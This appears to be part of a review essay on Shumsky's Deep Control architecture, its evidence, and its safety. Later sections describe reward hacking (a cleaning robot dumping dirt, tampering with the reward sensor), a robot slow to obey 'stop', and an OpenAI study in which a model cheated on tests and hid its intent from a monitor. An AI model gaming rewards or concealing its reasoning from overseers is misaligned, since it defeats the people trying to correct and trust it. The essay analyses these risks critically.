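The tests of ADAM and MARTI all come from their makers. The nearest outside evidence comes from HIMA, a different brain-based agent, though some of its developers also work at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. *Hierarchical intrinsically motivated agent planning behavior with dreaming in grid environments* (Dzhivelikian, Latyshev and colleagues, 2022) describes HIMA, which combines a model of the cortex based on Hawkins's work with a model of the basal ganglia. HIMA's upper level learns the action sequences that recur most often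 and uses each as a single action. This is close to what Deep Control does with morphemes, so the HIMA experiments test whether frequent sequences make good building blocks.

In one maze, four corridors met in the middle, and the agent had to get from the far end of a random corridor to a goal at the centre. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to the middle of one of the corridors. The two-level agent found it much faster than the same agent without the upper level, because it had learned to run the length of a corridor as one action. In a maze of four rooms with a few fixed starting points, the upper level again helped after the goal moved, but before that the agent took a less direct route. When the agent could start anywhere, few sequences were noticeably more common than others, so useful chains might not form, and the problem of indirect routes got worse.

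So a learned hierarchy can help, at least with two levels in a small maze. The results also support the concern about choosing chains by frequency, since the method worked when the agent kept repeating the same routes and did poorly when it didn't.

### Is the design needed?

Shumsky built Deep Control because he thought deep learning had no way to plan far ahead. Large neural networks now do long tasks without Deep Control. Language models working as agents write and debug software over hundreds of steps, on jobs that would take a skilled programmer hours. If each cognitive act takes a few tenths of a second, a person performs roughly 36,000 of them in a three-hour task, far more than the two or three steps of MARTI-4.

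These agents still make mistakes on long jobs, and some of the mistakes may well come from poor planning. But that doesn't mean a stack of symbolic layers would prevent them, and the jobs the agents do finish are strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs such a stack to carry out a task lasting hours.

Russell complained that machines relied on hierarchies supplied by people. A defender of Shumsky could argue that language models still do, in a looser sense, because they learned from text full of plans that people had written. Deep Control is supposed to find its hierarchy in its own experience, which would matter for a robot doing things nobody has described. This is a good reason to keep working on the problem, though neither ADAM nor MARTI has yet been shown to solve it.

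The practical arguments for the design are that it needs less computing, learns continually and makes plans people can read. The first has the best evidence, though most of it comes from other systems. In the 2019 talk, Shumsky estimated that AlphaZero had spent about 500 teraflops-years of computing on searching through options and only a few on updating its network. (A teraflops-year is a trillion operations a second for a year.) Large language models need data centres full of specialised processors, while MARTI-5 ran on a single ordinary processor. But MARTI-5 only plays Pong and Breakout, so the comparison doesn't show that Deep Control could do a language model's work with less computing.

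A fairer comparison gives two systems the same task. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* describes a robot controller that combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for standard networks that turn images and instructions into movements. On a harder version that was not in its training, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, while the standard networks failed every time. Training it took 1% of the energy used to train the standard networks. But the puzzle has a few exact rules, which suits symbolic reasoning, and the controller is not an example of Deep Control. Lappin (2025) reviewed such hybrids more widely and found more promising results when a network extracts features and passes them to a separate symbolic system.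 The other main type had mostly brought no substantial gains. MARTI would move towards the more promising type if Pivovarov and Shumsky add an image network at the input, as they plan.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning new things without losing the old ones, which neural networks often overwrite. MARTI-5 updates its tables at every step and has no separate training phase, but the paper doesn't test whether MARTI-5 still plays Pong well after learning Breakout. It can overwrite old learning too. At the learning rate Pivovarov and Shumsky used, 0.3, each update leaves 70% of an old value, so less than 3% is left after ten updates. A new skill would therefore interfere with an old one only if they share table entries. The evidence for HIMA is better. Dzhivelikian and colleagues ran it through 30 tasks in which the goal moved after 100 visits, and the two-level version did better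 on average. Its advantage was clearest in a set of tasks they chose because old habits got in the way of new goals. They also report that HIMA adapted more flexibly than comparable deep learning agents, though only in small grid mazes.

Shumsky and Baskov argue that the plans are readable because anyone can look up which context each layer has recognised and which plan it is carrying out. In MARTI-5, one can see which byte the program has identified as its own and how the columns voted. But a plan in Deep Control is a string of cluster labels, and someone still has to work out what each cluster means. That is manageable for the position of a racket but would be harder several layers up, where each label covers many different chains. Neither ADAM nor MARTI has yet produced a plan at that level.

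## What did Shumsky expect of general AI, and how was the book received?

The published description of Shumsky's book includes two questions about the future: how ever-stronger AI will fit into our lives, and what awaits us in the next 10–15 years (until 2029–2034, counting from 2019). The description answers neither and gives no date for general AI.

The period was in line with opinion at the time. *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity* (Smolin, 2020) reviews *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark had sorted experts by when they expected AI to surpass people and had put "virtually nobody" in the group that expected it within a few years. Smolin, a researcher at Moscow's Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, writes that this group was now growing. Many researchers put general AI between 2025 and 2035, and some put it earlier, whereas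 in 2016 even Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 had seemed bold. (That was his date for the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of progress. He had long predicted human-level AI for 2029.) Smolin agrees with Tegmark that such dates come more from popular myths about AI than from rigorous forecasting, so their similarity is weak evidence for any of them.

Shumsky wrote more about what he expected, though again without dates, in his 2022 article on ADAM, submitted in October 2021. He wrote that researchers had until recently regarded strong AI as a problem for the very distant future, and that the successes of deep learning had changed their minds within a few years. He expected the next step to be machines that plan their own behaviour and "understand" what they are doing and why. These would create a mass market for autonomous robots that learn, unlike existing robots, whose behaviour is programmed.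 He hoped that Deep Control would become the basis for the robots' operating systems and for specialised chips. His institute was already using ADAM in an automated stock-trading system it was developing.

Shumsky's article came out in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. Chatbots were therefore the first general-purpose learning machines to reach a mass market. They have no body and are not based on Deep Control. Robots may still follow, but Shumsky does not suggest in the article that chatbots would come first.

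Shumsky also described his own progress generously, calling ADAM a "working AGI model" in *Brain-inspired new AGI architectures*. The label is fair for a running program with an architecture intended for AGI, but misleading if it suggests general intelligence, since the tests he published that year covered a single layer on two simple control tasks.

### The upbringing of machines

Shumsky covers the social side of his outlook in a separate popular book, *Vospitanie mashin* (2021). The ordinary Russian word for training a machine is *obuchenie*, as in the Russian term for "machine learning". The title instead uses *vospitanie*, the word for raising a child, which includes teaching manners and morals.

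According to the publisher's description, Shumsky traces the succession of technological eras up to the present and treats machine intelligence as the start of a new digital economy and way of life. He warns that countries could lose their social stability and that the international order could become unstable. At the extreme, individuals and humanity as a whole could lose control over their own destiny. He proposes making the artificial mind as close as possible to the human one in its social instincts and humanistic values. He thinks this requires a practical programme for building a human-like psyche and a new science of machine education.

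This idea has some merit. People have long experience of raising children and are fairly good at predicting each other's behavior, and both would help them deal with a human-like machine. But human instincts include rivalry and a desire for dominance, and plenty of well-brought-up people have abused power once nobody could check them. A machine with human values and far greater ability might do the same.

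Upbringing also depends on what the child already likes. Praise works on a child who likes approval, and that liking comes from the brain's inborn reward system. ADAM has only its reward sensor, and if the sensor doesn't respond to praise, the robot will learn nothing from being praised. So the "social instincts" would have to be built into the reward before the upbringing could start, and the 2022 article has no proposal for how to do that.

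### Steering by reward

In the article, Shumsky grants the machine free will in the sense that it makes its own plans. People still control its motives by setting its rewards, but they do not give it orders.

For a machine like this, the word "stop" is just another observation. It will stop only if it has learned that stopping brings reward, and changing the reward affects its behavior only after a delay. For example, suppose a robot learns by the SARSA rule with a learning rate of 0.1, and for simplicity we ignore later rewards. It assigns one activity a value of 1, the reward that activity has always brought, and its next-best option a value of 0.5. Its owner now wants the activity to end and cuts the reward to 0. Each repetition multiplies the activity's value by 0.9, so the value is still 0.53 after six repetitions, and the robot switches only after the seventh, when it falls to 0.48.

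A harsh penalty works faster. With a reward of −10, the value drops to 1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = −0.1 after one performance. But the robot still has to perform the behaviour once, and in a high layer, where a single unit of behaviour might last for months, even one performance could be too many. Raising a reward may have no effect, because the robot learns of the increase only by trying the activity, and a planner that always picks the highest-valued option may never try it.

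Upbringing could help with the delay. A robot that had learned early on that ignoring the word "stop" brings penalties could obey at once in a new situation, if it saw that situation as similar to the old ones. An off switch that cuts the power works even if the robot doesn't see the similarity, which is a reason to have one whatever the robot has learned.

The more serious objection is that the machine may learn to get the reward without doing what people meant by it. The AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the first item in Shumsky's list of references, gives a standard example. A cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. If there are 20 pieces of dirt worth one point each, a robot that picks up each piece once earns 20 points, while one that picks up each piece five times earns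 100. Tripling the reward to encourage cleaning raises these totals to 60 and 300. Shumsky's method of steering makes cleaning more attractive relative to other tasks, but the robot still earns more by dumping the dirt than by leaving the floor clean.

Russell and Norvig advise rewarding the desired result, a clean floor, instead of the activity meant to produce it. This removes the motive for dumping dirt but not for interfering with the measurement, for example by covering the camera that checks the floor. A robot like ADAM that could reach its own reward sensor could in principle reward itself.

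How likely Deep Control would be to do this depends on its abilities. Its Planner compares options by their estimated future reward, so it will prefer a rewarding trick once it has learned the trick's value. But it builds its plans from chains it has often gone through, so a simple version must find the trick by chance before it can plan it. A version with many working layers could combine familiar chains in new ways, so this protection would weaken as the machine became more capable.

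Shumsky supports his choice of reinforcement learning with *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They argue that an agent which learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social skills and the other abilities that make up intelligence. Even if they are right about how a machine becomes capable, it may not do what its designers want, since the dirt-dumping robot is also maximising its reward.

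People don't set all of the reward, either. Pivovarov and Shumsky gave MARTI-4 rewards for surprise with no matching penalty. Suppose that the racket drifts away from the ball until the program predicts that it will lose the point, and then gets back in time. The program is rewarded for the recovery but not penalised for the drifting, so it could come to favour narrow escapes over good positioning. The reward would fade as the program learned to predict its own recoveries, and Pivovarov and Shumsky report no behaviour of this kind. But a similarly lopsided reward did cause trouble in a 1998 simulation by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They rewarded their program whenever its bicycle moved towards a goal and didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this can be prevented if the agent loses as much reward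 when it retreats as it gained when it advanced. Shumsky's earlier notion of "joy" came closer to meeting that condition, since it subtracted the unpleasant surprises.

An experiment at OpenAI shows how changing the reward can fail to have the intended effect in a much more capable system. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that cheated on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* reports that when such reasoning was penalised heavily in training, the model learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat.

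Deep Control might do somewhat better on this point. A language model's actions can differ from its written reasoning, whereas Deep Control's Decoder carries out the chain of symbols that the Planner has chosen. A penalty on a plan would therefore count against carrying it out. But the machine could choose another chain with the same effect, and someone would have to recognise what that chain meant before penalising it as well.

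### Russell's alternative

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), from which Shumsky takes his quotation about planning, is mostly about this problem. Russell wants restrained, altruistic machines that pursue people's goals instead of their own. This need not conflict with Shumsky's idea of free will, since a machine could make all its own plans for achieving someone else's goals. Shumsky and Russell differ instead on the machine's goal. Shumsky's machine tries to maximise the reward it receives, whereas Russell's is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour, including any rewards they give, as evidence about it. Russell's machine has no reason to tamper with the reward sensor, because that would only spoil its evidence.

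The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows only good plans, the expected value is 6, because a blocked plan is worth 0. A machine that was certain the plan was good would expect 10 either way and gain nothing by letting the owner decide.

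The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner is wrong with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 20% this is 4, twice the value of going ahead, but at 40% asking is worth no more than going ahead. Russell's approach also requires the machine to infer what people want from behaviour that is often careless or inconsistent, and nobody has a complete method for that. It does address what a reward stands for, which Shumsky's article does not. No reply by Shumsky to the objection has been found, although the description of *Vospitanie mashin* shows that he takes the loss of human control seriously.

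### Reception

A few searches found no signed review of *Machine Intelligence*, no reader reviews and no discussion of it on Habr, a Russian site where programmers publish articles. The searches did not cover rating sites or course syllabuses. MARTI-5, by Pivovarov and Shumsky, cites the book. Since Shumsky is a co-author, the citation shows that he still builds on the book, but it is not evidence of the book's influence on others.

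Shumsky's articles have few recorded citations. Math-Net.Ru's *Shumsky, Sergei Aleksandrovich*, his page on a Russian portal for mathematical journals, lists four citations of the ADAM article and none of *Brain-inspired new AGI architectures*. These counts are incomplete and cover the articles, not the book. Editors in his field evidently thought the theory was worth publishing. The journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* (Automation and Remote Control) accepted the ADAM article within three months, after one revision, and another journal printed *Brain-inspired new AGI architectures* among its plenary reports.
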